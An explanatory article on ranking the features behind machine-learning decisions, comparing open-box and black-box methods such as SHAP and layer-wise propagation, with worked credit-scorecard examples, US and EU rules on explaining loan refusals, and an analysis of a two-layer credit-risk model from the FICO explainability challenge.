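# Open-box and black-box explanation of machine-learning models: ranking features with and without a model's internal components

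## What a ranking explanation is, and what access to the model it uses

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples how to turn a description of a case into an output. The items in the description are the model's features. For a loan application, the features might include the applicant's age, income and number of recent credit inquiries, and the output might be a probability of default or a decision to lend or refuse. Many models combine their features through calculations that no applicant, and often no engineer, can follow, so researchers have developed various methods for explaining the outputs. One common kind of explanation, a ranking explanation, gives each feature a score for its part in the output and lists the features in order of score.

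*Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a refused loan as an example. A bank runs a model on a customer's application, the model outputs a refusal, and the customer asks why. The bank scores every feature of the application and reports the one with the highest score, or the top few. If the number of credit inquiries in the last seven days scores highest, the bank gives that as the reason. (Banks often refuse customers with many recent inquiries, to stop people from quickly opening accounts at several banks.) These scores are local, meaning that they apply only to this application, and another refused customer may get the same reasons in a different order. A developer or an auditor may prefer global scores, which rate each feature's importance to the model as a whole.

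The bank can compute its scores in two ways. For a black-box explanation, it runs the model on the application, changes some of the values, runs it again, and works out the scores from the outputs alone. For an open-box explanation, which much of the literature calls "white-box", it uses the model's internal components: its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its structure, its activations (the intermediate values that arise as it processes an input) or its gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each input changes). Authors define the two categories slightly differently. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) defines a black-box method as one that uses only the model's interface. *UNBOX* (2026), which studies image classifiers, works in a stricter setting where the interface supplies only output probabilities. Gradients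 are harder to classify because a model's owner could offer them through an interface, but most authors count them as internal. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026), for instance, lists architecture, parameters and gradients as the information a white-box method needs.

### A contribution compared with what?

To say that a feature contributed to a refusal is to compare the refusal with what the model would have returned otherwise. One way to define "otherwise" is to pick a baseline, a single reference input against which to measure contributions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests an all-black image for image classifiers. Different baselines can produce different rankings, each correct for its own comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two numbers, with the input (1, 1). With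 the baseline (0, 0), each number gets half the credit, but with (1, 0) the second number gets all of it because only that number differs from the baseline.

The other way is to assume a population distribution, which gives probabilities for the feature values. The score uses these probabilities to work out what the model would do if some features were unknown or different. Bertossi and colleagues show why a bank needs such a distribution. Suppose the bank refuses a customer, Alice, and a clerk finds one past customer who was born in Luxembourg, matched Alice in everything else, and got the loan. Changing Alice's birthplace to Luxembourg would reverse the decision, but her birthplace is a poor reason for the refusal because the bank also refused nearly everyone else who matched her in all but birthplace. A score that averages over the population gives birthplace a value close to zero.

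People who compute these scores have only a sample of the population, such as the training data, so they assume a simple distribution. A uniform distribution makes every combination of feature values equally likely. A product distribution takes the frequency of each value from the data but treats the features as independent, so it gives weight to combinations that may rarely occur.

### The Shapley value and the SHAP score

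With the comparison settled, there remains the problem of features that act together. If the model refuses only applicants who have both a low income and many inquiries, how much of the refusal belongs to each? The usual answer comes from the theory of cooperative games, where a group of players earns a joint payoff and has to divide it. Let the players join one at a time, in some order, and credit each with the change in payoff at the moment of joining. The credit depends on the order, so take the average over all possible orders. This average is the player's Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who introduced it in 1953. For a player *i* among *n* players forming the set *N*, with *v(S)* as the payoff of a group *S*, it is

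$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what player *i* adds to the payoff of group *S*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all four of these properties: the values add up to the whole payoff, interchangeable players receive the same value, a player who never changes the payoff receives nothing, and the values for a combination of two games are the same combination of the two games' values.

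In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied this to machine-learning models under the name SHAP. The features are the players, and the payoff of a group of features is the model's expected output given the values of those features and no others:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the input to explain, and *X* is an input drawn at random from the population distribution. The SHAP score of a feature is its Shapley value in this game. It is negative when the feature lowered the output.

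A simple example is a model with two binary features that outputs 1 only if both are 1. Suppose the four possible inputs are equally likely and the input to explain is (1, 1). The expected output is 1/4 when neither feature is known, 1/2 when one is known to be 1 (since the other is 1 half the time), and 1 when both are known. A feature therefore adds 1/4 if it becomes known first and 1/2 if it becomes known second. By symmetry, each feature's average over the two orders is 3/8.

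The two scores sum to 3/4, which is the model's output, 1, minus its average output, 1/4. This property, called completeness, means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, which can be a population average or the output at a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues value it most where the size of the output matters and not just its label, as when a model sets an insurance premium. Completeness guarantees the total but not a sensible division of credit between the features, since scores of 3/4 and 0 would also satisfy it.

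Changing only the population can break the tie. Suppose the first feature is 1 for 90 per cent of people and the second is independently 1 for half. The average output is now 0.45. Knowing only the first feature raises it to 0.5, and knowing only the second raises it to 0.9. The first feature's SHAP score is 0.075 and the second's is 0.475. The model and input are the same, but the second feature now ranks far ahead because almost everyone shares the first feature's value.

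### Using the internals and depending on them

One person could compute the scores of 3/8 by running the two-feature model on all four inputs. Another could open the model, find a single AND gate, and calculate the scores from it. Both get the same scores because the scores depend only on the outputs and the population. So a computation can use the internals even when the resulting score does not depend on them. A score is implementation-dependent if it can differ between two models that give equal outputs on every input but work differently inside.

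*On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) points out that if two models give the same outputs for every input, internal differences between them cannot affect scores computed from queries alone, because the procedure uses only inputs and outputs. KernelSHAP, a widely used black-box method, runs the model on many versions of the input with some features replaced, then fits a weighted linear formula to the outputs to estimate the SHAP scores. Two runs may give slightly different scores because of random sampling, which is unrelated to the model's internals.

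Other methods use the model's internals but still return scores that depend only on its input-output function. Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, convert a small neural network into a logical circuit and use the circuit's structure to compute the same SHAP scores far faster than by querying the network. Gradients are another example, since a function's slope is the same however the function is implemented.

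Scores can depend on a model's implementation when the method follows the model's own steps. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT both pass a neural network's output back through the layers to the inputs by local rules. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) observe that these rules replace slopes with finite differences, which do not in general combine across layers as slopes do, so the scores can change when a different sequence of steps computes the same function. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless record both methods as implementation-invariant under their standard rules. That is hard to reconcile with the counterexample in the 2017 paper, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) still treats the violation of invariance as a flaw of LRP in general.

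Some rankings score the model's internal units instead of its inputs. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a short post on attribution methods, discusses how strongly each feature in one hidden layer of a network drives each feature in a later one. It applies the usual requirements to pairs of layers: the scores must not depend on how the network computes the later layer from the earlier one, and they must add up to the later feature's value (completeness). A black-box explanation cannot produce such a ranking, because the layers are part of the implementation and a second model with the same outputs may have nothing that corresponds to them. In the comments, one reader doubted that any sensible rule could satisfy completeness. The reply, offered tentatively, was that scores without some such limit on their total hardly count as attributions.

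### Should the implementation count?

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires that two models giving equal outputs on every input receive equal scores. They argue that attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the inputs, and that this definition does not mention how the network gets from one to the other. They also note that a network often has more parameters than its function needs, so different parameter values can yield the same function, and the random starting point of training may determine which values result. If scores depended on the implementation, two such training runs could give a refused applicant two different lists of reasons, although the models would treat every possible applicant identically. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) raises the same concern, that scores may otherwise reflect unimportant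 features of a model's structure.

A model's internal structure matters for some purposes. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares two systems that add whole numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number *p*. They give the same answers with the same confidence, but one is a lookup table that stores a separate answer for each pair of numbers, while the other applies a single rule to all pairs. An engineer can alter one stored answer without affecting the rest, whereas altering the rule changes the answers everywhere. For *p* = 5, the lookup table permits 100 independent changes to the predictions and the shared rule permits 4. Anyone who wants to repair or modify such a system needs to know which kind it is, and cannot find out by querying it.

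The dispute bears on faithfulness, the degree to which a ranking matches what drives the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that many tests of faithfulness rest on an unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, do not make this assumption. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation reproduces the model's outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's steps also match the model's internal steps.

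Lžičař's pair of systems is a clear counterexample to the assumption, so violating implementation invariance does not by itself prove a method unfaithful. The pair gives weaker support for ranking inputs differently depending on the implementation. The two numbers contribute symmetrically to the sum in both systems, and a pair of scores cannot express the difference between a table and a rule. That difference appears when someone changes the system, and a list of input features does not describe such changes.

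Whether two models that make the same decisions should get the same explanation therefore depends on who is asking. A refused applicant wants to know which facts in the application led to the refusal, and could fairly object if rewriting the software reordered the reasons without changing any decision. An engineer who asks how this particular model reaches its outputs should expect different mechanisms to have different explanations. Even the engineer will want to ignore some differences, though. Image networks often follow one linear operation with another, and merging the two leaves the function unchanged but may change propagation scores. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) recommends rewriting the network into a standard form before explaining it. This treats some of the structure as noise and keeps the rest, and someone with full access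 to the weights still has to decide which parts to keep. Lžičař obtained both 100 and 4 from the same trained network, depending on which internal changes the analysis allowed.

### Why people choose one or the other

Often the person who wants the explanation does not have the model and has to use a black-box method. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, cite COMPAS, a score for the risk that an offender will reoffend, whose workings its maker Northpointe kept as a trade secret. Even an owner with full access may prefer a black-box method because it works on every kind of model. A bank that replaces its decision trees with a neural network can keep the same explanation method and compare the explanations from before and after the change. Bertossi and colleagues call black-box explanations the "golden standard".

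The most common reason for using a model's internals is speed. Calculating exact SHAP values by brute force requires the payoff of all 2^*n* subsets of *n* features, which Sarpong and Commey judge generally infeasible above 20 features. For several kinds of model, the problem is provably hard even with access to the internals. Sampling only a few orderings of the features can still take many runs. A small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and Sundararajan and colleagues count 10,000 runs of the network for each ordering. Their own gradient-based method needs between 20 and 300 runs. LRP needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

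Access to a model's internals can also make exact scores possible. For decision trees and certain logical circuits, algorithms that use the model's structure can compute exact SHAP scores in a reasonable time, so sampling error can't change the order of two features with close scores. Some people also want to understand the mechanism for its own sake. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on the internal computations of neural networks. One aim of this research is to predict how a system will behave in untested situations. The survey leaves open whether current methods are good enough for the failures that matter most.

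A ranking explanation doesn't require a model that a person can read. Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, rules and linear models as the kinds that people generally accept as understandable. A reader can follow a small tree from the first question to the decision without any scores. Whether an explanation is open-box or black-box depends on the access it uses, not on whether the model is readable. A bank may compute gradients through a network with millions of weights that make sense to no one, which is an open-box explanation of an unreadable model. It may also query a three-question tree without looking at the questions, which is a black-box explanation of a readable one. Bertossi and León follow a common habit of using the terms differently, calling a decision tree open-box because it is simple and a neural network black-box because its insides are hard to understand. Some models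 fall between readable and unreadable, such as a two-layer credit-risk model whose designers planned the explanation together with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg advise checking any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Their example is attention, the weights inside a language model that govern how much each word draws on the others. Researchers had treated these weights as a ready-made explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on whether they reflect how the model reaches its output.

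## Credit scorecards: points lost as the reasons for refusal

The simplest open-box ranking in wide use comes from the credit scorecard, which is a table of points. For each feature of an application, such as the age of the applicant's oldest account, the card lists bands of values and the points each band earns. The lender adds up the points and lends if the total reaches a pass mark. If the lender refuses, it uses the card to see how many points the applicant lost on each feature and gives the largest losses as the reasons.

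The lender counts points lost on a feature from a reference value, which can be the most points the feature can earn or an average over other applicants. The choice can change the reason given for refusal. For example, an invented scorecard has four features and a pass mark of 160. One feature, utilisation, is the share of the applicant's credit limits already in use.

| Feature | Applicant's points | Maximum | Average | Lost from maximum | Lost from average |
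|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 20 | 60 | 45 | 40 | 25 |
| Inquiries | 30 | 50 | 48 | 20 | 18 |
| Account age | 25 | 70 | 35 | 45 | 10 |
| Late payments | 55 | 60 | 50 | 5 | −5 |
| Total | 130 | 240 | 178 | 110 | 48 |

The applicant scores 130 and the lender refuses the application. If points lost are counted from the maximum, account age is the main reason for refusal, with 45 points lost, just ahead of utilisation. Utilisation comes first, with 25 points lost, if they are counted from the average instead, and account age drops to third. The average applicant earns only half of the 70 points for account age, so this applicant is just 10 points below average on it.

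Measuring lost points against the maximum shows where the applicant had most to gain, and measuring them against the average shows what set the applicant apart from other people. Neither method considers what the applicant can change. A borrower can pay down a credit card within months, but can only wait for an account to get older.

### Points lost and the SHAP score

The last column of the table is also a list of SHAP scores with the signs reversed. A scorecard is an additive model: its output is a sum of terms, each of which depends on one feature. Write $g_i(x_i)$ for the points that feature *i* earns, and suppose that the features are independent in the population. Before the lender knows the applicant's utilisation, the expected points for it are the population average, 45. Once the lender knows it, they are 20. The expected points for the other features stay as they were, so the expected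 total falls by 25 whichever features the lender already knew. The Shapley value averages this change over all orders, and the average of equal numbers is that number:

$$\phi_i=g_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[g_i(X_i)\bigr]$$

The SHAP scores on the invented card are therefore −25, −18, −10 and +5. They sum to −48, which is the applicant's total of 130 minus the average total of 178, as completeness requires.

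The points lost from the maximum are also Shapley values, calculated against a single baseline, an imaginary applicant with full points on every feature. By the same argument, the values are −40, −20, −45 and −5. The two rankings use the same formula and differ only in what the applicant is compared with.

An outsider without the card can find both sets of numbers by changing one feature at a time, provided the lender's system returns the total score. The outsider submits the original application, then resubmits it with utilisation in each of the other bands. The highest total is 170, so the applicant lost 40 points from the maximum. An outsider who also knows what share of the population falls into each band can calculate the weighted average of the totals, which is 155 and puts the applicant 25 points below average. Testing all four features, with five bands each, takes 17 runs, one for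 the original application and four for each feature.

These runs do not reveal the card's actual points, because the lender could add 15 points to every utilisation band and subtract 15 from every inquiries band without changing anyone's total. This applicant would then have 35 points for utilisation and 15 for inquiries. A lender that reported the feature with the fewest points would switch its reason from utilisation to inquiries, although it would treat every applicant exactly as before. Raw points are therefore an implementation-dependent score, but points lost are not, because a feature's maximum and average shift by the same 15 points as the applicant's own. Access to the card makes the 17 runs unnecessary but adds no information to either ranking.

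The outsider learns less if the system returns only a decision. Moving utilisation to its best band raises the total to 170, and moving account age to its best band raises it to 175, so either change turns the refusal into an approval. The outsider sees only the two approvals and can't tell from them which feature lost more points.

SHAP scores also depend on whether the features are independent. People who use most of their credit limits may also tend to pay late. Suppose that learning this applicant's utilisation lowers the expected points for late payments from 50 to 40, that learning the late-payment record raises the expected points for utilisation from 45 to 47, and that the other two features are independent of both. Utilisation then contributes −35 if it becomes known first and −27 if it becomes known after late payments, so its SHAP score is the average, −31. The score for late payments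 rises from 5 to 11. The card has not changed, so a lender cannot calculate these scores from the card and the averages alone. It also needs to know how the features are related in the population.

Correlation can give a nonzero SHAP score to a feature that earns no points. If applicants give a postcode that the scorecard doesn't use, the postcode may still help to predict utilisation, and learning it then changes the expected total. A lender can avoid this by assuming a product distribution, which treats the features as independent. Each feature's SHAP score is then its points minus its average points, whatever the real correlations are.

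### What US law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain refusals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B. Under the regulation's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to notify a refused consumer, and must either give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

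The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, lets lenders choose their method and describes two that qualify. A lender can pick the features on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, as in the last column of the table, or furthest below the average of applicants whose total scores were at or slightly above the pass mark. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either one.

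The two methods can disagree. Suppose that applicants who just pass the invented card average 34 points for utilisation, 47 for inquiries, 32 for account age and 47 for late payments, a total of 160. Compared with these averages, the refused applicant lost 17 points on inquiries, 14 on utilisation and 7 on account age, and gained 8 on late payments, so inquiries is now the main reason for refusal. The advantage of this comparison over the others is that the differences add up to 30, the number of points by which the applicant missed the pass mark.

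Neither of the CFPB's methods uses the maximum as its reference point. Both put account age third on this card, while the maximum puts it first, and the commentary does not define "substantially similar". The applicant may not see the difference on a card this short. The regulation prescribes no order for the reasons, and the CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help, so the lender could list utilisation, inquiries and account age under every method. On a card with thirty features, the choice of reference point affects which ones are listed.

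The lender has more freedom in describing the reasons than in choosing them. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. CFPB's archived blog post *Innovation spotlight on providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models* presented this as flexibility that could suit AI models. But the reasons must relate to factors that the lender scored, and the lender may not omit a principal reason just because the applicant would find it puzzling. A lender that named the postcode in the example above because of a SHAP score would be citing a factor that its scorecard never used.

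The reasons some lenders must give depend on how they reach a decision as well as on the decision itself. Suppose a loan officer reviews every application that passes the scorecard. If the card refuses an applicant, the CFPB requires the reasons to come from the card. If the officer refuses one, they must come from the officer's review, even where the card scored the same factors. Two lenders could therefore refuse exactly the same people and have to give them different reasons, and an outsider who saw only the decisions could not tell which reasons were required. Similarly, a lender that automatically refuses every applicant with a past bankruptcy must name the bankruptcy, regardless of the applicant's score.

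The CFPB has changed its guidance on complex models but not these rules. In a 2022 circular, it told lenders that they could not excuse a failure to comply by calling their technology "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022). A second circular dealt with AI models and the agency's sample refusal forms. The agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Its 2026 amendments to the regulation took effect in July and concern discrimination claims based on unequal effects, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose lending programmes (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). They leave in place the duty to give specific reasons and the commentary on choosing them.

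### What EU law requires

European Union law addresses the same problem through data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people who face automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it disclosed a score that, despite the refusal, indicated very good credit standing.

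An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to hand over the woman's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. For a scorecard, this would amount to disclosing the whole card. The expert also asked for scores from the same calculation in the six months before and after the woman's score, so that she could check the company's account.

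The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled instead that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and easily understood form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet that requirement, and the company cannot excuse itself by saying that its calculations are too complex to explain. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman how far different personal data would have changed the result. On the invented scorecard, the lender could write that with utilisation in the best band the score would have been 170 and the loan approved.

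A lender can produce that sentence from inputs and outputs alone, but it has to run the right model, because the explanation must concern the procedure the company actually used. If the real assessment differed from the equally weighted one, the company has to explain the difference. Someone who receives only the explanation cannot check this, which was the Vienna court's worry.

A company that considers the information a trade secret must disclose it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. So an official may examine a model's internals on behalf of an applicant who sees only a summary. The judges held that Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

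### Points lost on models that do not simply add

When features interact, points lost and SHAP scores differ. Suppose the lender takes a further 20 points from anyone whose utilisation and inquiries are both poor. This applicant's are, so the total drops to 110. Moving utilisation to its best band now gains 60 points, its own 40 plus the 20-point penalty. Moving inquiries to its best band gains 40. Making both changes gains only 80, because changing one feature at a time counts the penalty twice. The Shapley value, measured from the same maximum, splits the penalty equally and gives 50 points to utilisation and 30 to inquiries. By both measures, utilisation overtakes account age, which still accounts for 45.

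Models with a second layer can contain such interactions, and large neural networks can contain a great many. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues tried both kinds of ranking on such models in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*. All six authors work at Equifax, the credit bureau that developed NeuroDecision, a neural network whose explanations rated best in every comparison they report. NeuroDecision is monotonic, meaning each feature can push the score in only one direction. For example, a larger overdue debt can never raise the score.

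They began by explaining a network with a simpler stand-in. They built a NeuroDecision model with 30 features and, on the same features, a logistic regression, which gives each feature one fixed weight. Points lost are easy to compute for the regression, as the distance between the applicant's value and the best value, multiplied by the weight. For 95 per cent of consumers, the two models' lists of reasons differed in content or order. One consumer's largest loss in the network came from debts sent to collection, but in the regression it came from credit card utilisation, which was not among the network's top four reasons. The regression's weights were fully open but had not produced the network's decision, so these differences are good evidence against stand-ins.

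The team then compared NeuroDecision with an unconstrained network, using 56 features to predict defaults on subprime car loans. Of the reasons that the unconstrained network produced, 99.79 per cent differed from NeuroDecision's in order or content. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because swapping two reasons counts as a difference and the team gives no figure for how far two monotonic networks would differ from each other. Two models that score people differently should also give different reasons. A more troubling result is that, in one example, the unconstrained network gave a higher score for a larger overdue debt, so an explanation faithful to the model on this point would be useless as advice.

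For the SHAP comparison, McBurnett and colleagues prefer the maximum to the average as a reference. They argue that SHAP values measured from the average explain how a consumer got a score of 600 but not why the lender refused credit, and they would exclude any explanation that uses other consumers' data. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with Regulation B, because both methods in its official commentary use other applicants' averages.

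Their preferred reference can also fail on unconstrained models. They built an ideal applicant from the supposedly best value of each feature. In NeuroDecision, every SHAP score measured from that applicant was zero or negative, as points lost should be. In the unconstrained network, one consumer's scores were all positive. By completeness, that consumer outscored the ideal applicant, so the reference was not a maximum. The same happened with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, where the ideal applicant scored 964 and some real consumers scored more. When features interact, the best value of one can depend on the others, so combining the separate best values may not produce the highest-scoring applicant.

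NeuroDecision's result follows from its monotonicity constraint. Because increasing a feature's value can move the score in only one direction, replacing an ideal value with a real one can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, whatever the order of replacement. Any monotonic model would pass the same test, including a monotonic version of XGBoost, which the study did not try. The constraint seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. On personal loans from a European lender, NeuroDecision with 30 features separated defaulters from payers almost as well as XGBoost with 80, with a Gini coefficient (a standard measure of that separation) of 0.421 against 0.424. The examples of misleading SHAP reasons are plots for individual consumers, and the study does not report how common such cases are.

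## A two-layer credit-risk model that ranks reasons by its own weights

In April 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation, or FICO, which produces credit scores, announced a public competition in explainable machine learning. FICO (2018) argued that machine-learning models could not satisfy regulators or customers without explanations. It supplied about 10,000 applications from homeowners for credit lines secured on their homes. Each had 23 features from credit-bureau files and a label for whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on a payment within 24 months of opening the account, as about half did.

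Most entrants trained a model too complicated to follow and explained it afterwards. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) designed the model and its explanation together, so that the model's intermediate calculations could also be used to explain its output. They expected to lose little accuracy, because all 23 features already meant something to a lender and most algorithms perform about equally well on such data. Their design resembles older credit scores that group features by subject. FICO's own score combines five groups, of which payment history is the largest at 35 per cent, according to *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021).

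### Buckets, groups and a second layer

The model first sorts each feature's values into buckets and assigns each bucket points, as a scorecard does, except that more points mean more risk. ExternalRiskEstimate, for example, combines other risk markers into a single number that is higher for safer borrowers. A value up to 63 gets 1.799 points, 64 to 70 gets 1.017, 71 to 75 gets 0.269, 76 to 80 gets −0.326, and anything higher gets −1.094. Missing values have their own buckets. The team set the boundaries by repeatedly splitting each feature at the value that best separated defaulters from payers.

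The points never fall as the estimate gets worse, because the team imposed a monotonicity constraint. Training sets the five numbers indirectly, through one increment for a value below 64, another for a value below 71, and so on, and no increment may be negative. For an applicant with a value of 61, all four increments (0.782, 0.748, 0.595 and 0.768) are added to a starting figure of −1.094, for a total of 1.799. FICO had asked for such constraints on several features. They prevent results like that of the unconstrained network in the Equifax study, which gave a higher score for a larger overdue debt.

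The team divided the features by subject into ten groups, called subscales. Delinquency contains four features about late payments, while ExternalRiskEstimate is a subscale by itself. Each subscale has its own logistic regression, which adds up the points of its features and a constant and converts the total into a probability of default. A second logistic regression multiplies the ten probabilities by weights, adds them up with another constant, and converts the result into the final probability:

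$$r_k=\sigma\Bigl(b_k+\sum_{p\in k}f_p(x_p)\Bigr),\qquad r=\sigma\Bigl(b+\sum_{k=1}^{10}\alpha_k r_k\Bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $f_p(x_p)$ is the points for feature *p*, $r_k$ is the risk from subscale *k*, $\alpha_k$ is that subscale's weight, and $b_k$ and $b$ are constants. The weights cannot be negative, so a higher subscale risk never lowers the final risk. The model has the form of a small neural network with most of its connections removed. The simplest way to train it is to fit each subscale separately to predict default, then fit the second layer to the subscales' outputs. Each output can then be read as the risk of default judged from that subscale's few features alone.

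### The ranking, worked for one applicant

The ranking takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the application and store a score for every feature (its points) and every subscale (its risk multiplied by its weight).
2. Keep the two subscales with the highest scores.
3. Within each of them, keep the two features with the highest scores, or the only feature if there is just one.
4. List the features of the higher subscale first, then those of the other, in order of feature score within each.

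Bertossi and colleagues wanted to use this ranking as an open-box standard for comparison, but they had to rebuild the model because the 2018 paper left out details and the online demonstration did not seem to follow it. They also changed the buckets so that each feature has one bucket and one score. The original ranking scores overlapping intervals separately, so one feature can appear twice. For example, for a demonstration applicant with a 95.2 per cent risk, the third reason Chen and colleagues list is that the average age of the applicant's accounts is 48 months or less, and the fourth is that it is 69 months or less.

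It classified 1,020 of 1,975 test applicants as high risk. Bertossi and colleagues publish the full calculation for one of them:

| Subscale | Risk | Weight | Subscale score | Highest feature score in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 0.6847 | 2.545 | 1.7425 | 1.0046 |
| ExternalRiskEstimate | 0.8262 | 1.566 | 1.2934 | 2.9896 |
| Revolving balance | 0.6500 | 1.924 | 1.2505 | 1.3938 |
| Trade open time | 0.4690 | 2.527 | 1.1842 | 0.2960 |
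| Satisfactory trades | 0.4513 | 2.156 | 0.9729 | 0.0001 |
| Inquiry | 0.3172 | 3.004 | 0.9529 | 0.8318 |
| Utilisation | 0.6490 | 0.987 | 0.6406 | 0.8562 |
| Instalment loans | 0.5273 | 0.913 | 0.4817 | 1.4898 |
| Trades with balance | 0.6113 | 0.296 | 0.1808 | 0.4528 |
| Trade frequency | 0.4425 | 0.359 | 0.1588 | 0.2653 |

(A "trade" is a credit account.) The subscale scores add up to 8.86. The final risk is 0.6146, above the limit of 0.5, so the model rejects the applicant. These figures imply a second-layer constant of about −8.39, so the model rejects anyone whose subscale scores total more than about 8.39.

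Delinquency and ExternalRiskEstimate have the two highest subscale scores, and ExternalRiskEstimate contains only one feature, so the applicant gets three reasons. Bertossi and colleagues rank the percentage of accounts never delinquent first, the worst delinquency of the last 12 months second and ExternalRiskEstimate third. But in their table the percentage never delinquent scores 0.5686 and the worst recent delinquency scores 1.0046, so under the fourth step the worst recent delinquency should come first.

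### What the ranking takes from the structure

ExternalRiskEstimate has the highest score of all 23 features, nearly three times that of recent delinquency, but comes last of the three reasons. The feature with the second-highest score, the number of instalment loans with a balance, does not appear because its subscale ranks eighth. This is partly reasonable, because points in different subscales pass through different regressions and weights and so affect the final risk by different amounts. But the ranking corrects for this only at the level of the subscale. All the selected features in a higher-ranked subscale go ahead of everything in the next one, including any that contributed little to their subscale's rank.

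The second-layer weights are the same for every applicant, so the same subscales tend to rank highest. Bertossi and colleagues found that the four most common first reasons all came from the three subscales with weights above 2.5, and that ExternalRiskEstimate never came first for any of the 1,020 applicants. Trade frequency can never score more than its weight of 0.359, so it could reach the top two only if at least eight other subscales scored no more than that. Even if the remaining subscale scored the maximum of 3.004, the total would be at most 6.24, and the model would approve the applicant. The same argument rules out trades with balance. Five of the 23 features therefore can never be a reason for refusal, although they also have little influence on the final risk.

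A heavily weighted subscale can be listed as a reason even when the applicant's record on it is favourable. If this applicant's inquiry risk had been 0.44 instead of 0.3172, the inquiry subscale would have scored 1.32 and pushed ExternalRiskEstimate off the list. The lender would have cited recent inquiries, although the inquiry features alone predicted that the applicant would probably pay. This happens because the ranking measures each subscale from a risk of zero, which no applicant has. In the extreme case of the satisfactory-trades subscale, the only feature scores 0.0001, and nearly all of the subscale's 0.97 comes from its constant.

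Changing the reference point can reverse the order, as it can with points lost on a scorecard. Measured from a risk of 0.5, which is close to the average in these data, ExternalRiskEstimate contributes (0.8262 − 0.5) × 1.566 = 0.51 and Delinquency contributes 0.47, so ExternalRiskEstimate would be the main reason for the refusal.

The ranking also does not account for the points the applicant would have earned in other buckets. The applicant's ExternalRiskEstimate is 61, which falls in the worst bucket. The best bucket starts at 81 and earns zero points in the rebuilt model. Moving from the worst bucket to the best cuts the subscale's risk from 0.83 to about 0.19 and the final risk from 0.61 to about 0.37, which reverses the refusal. Bertossi and colleagues report that changing either of the two Delinquency features cannot reverse it, because all their buckets have similar weights, between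 1.5 and 1.9. That range does not fit the scores of 0.5686 and 1.0046 in the table, so a reader cannot confirm the claim from the published numbers. If the claim is right, changing the feature in either of the first two reasons given to the applicant could not have changed the decision, but changing the one in the third could have.

This limit comes from the ranking, since someone with access to the model's internals can look up every bucket as easily as the current one.

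The scores also depend on the implementation. For an ExternalRiskEstimate of 61, the original and rebuilt models give almost the same risk, about 0.82 and 0.83, but the original assigns 1.799 points and the rebuilt one 2.9896. The gap between the worst and best buckets is nearly the same in both models (2.89 and 2.99), and the subscale's constant offsets most of the difference in points. In a subscale with several features, a shift like this could change which two features the lender reports.

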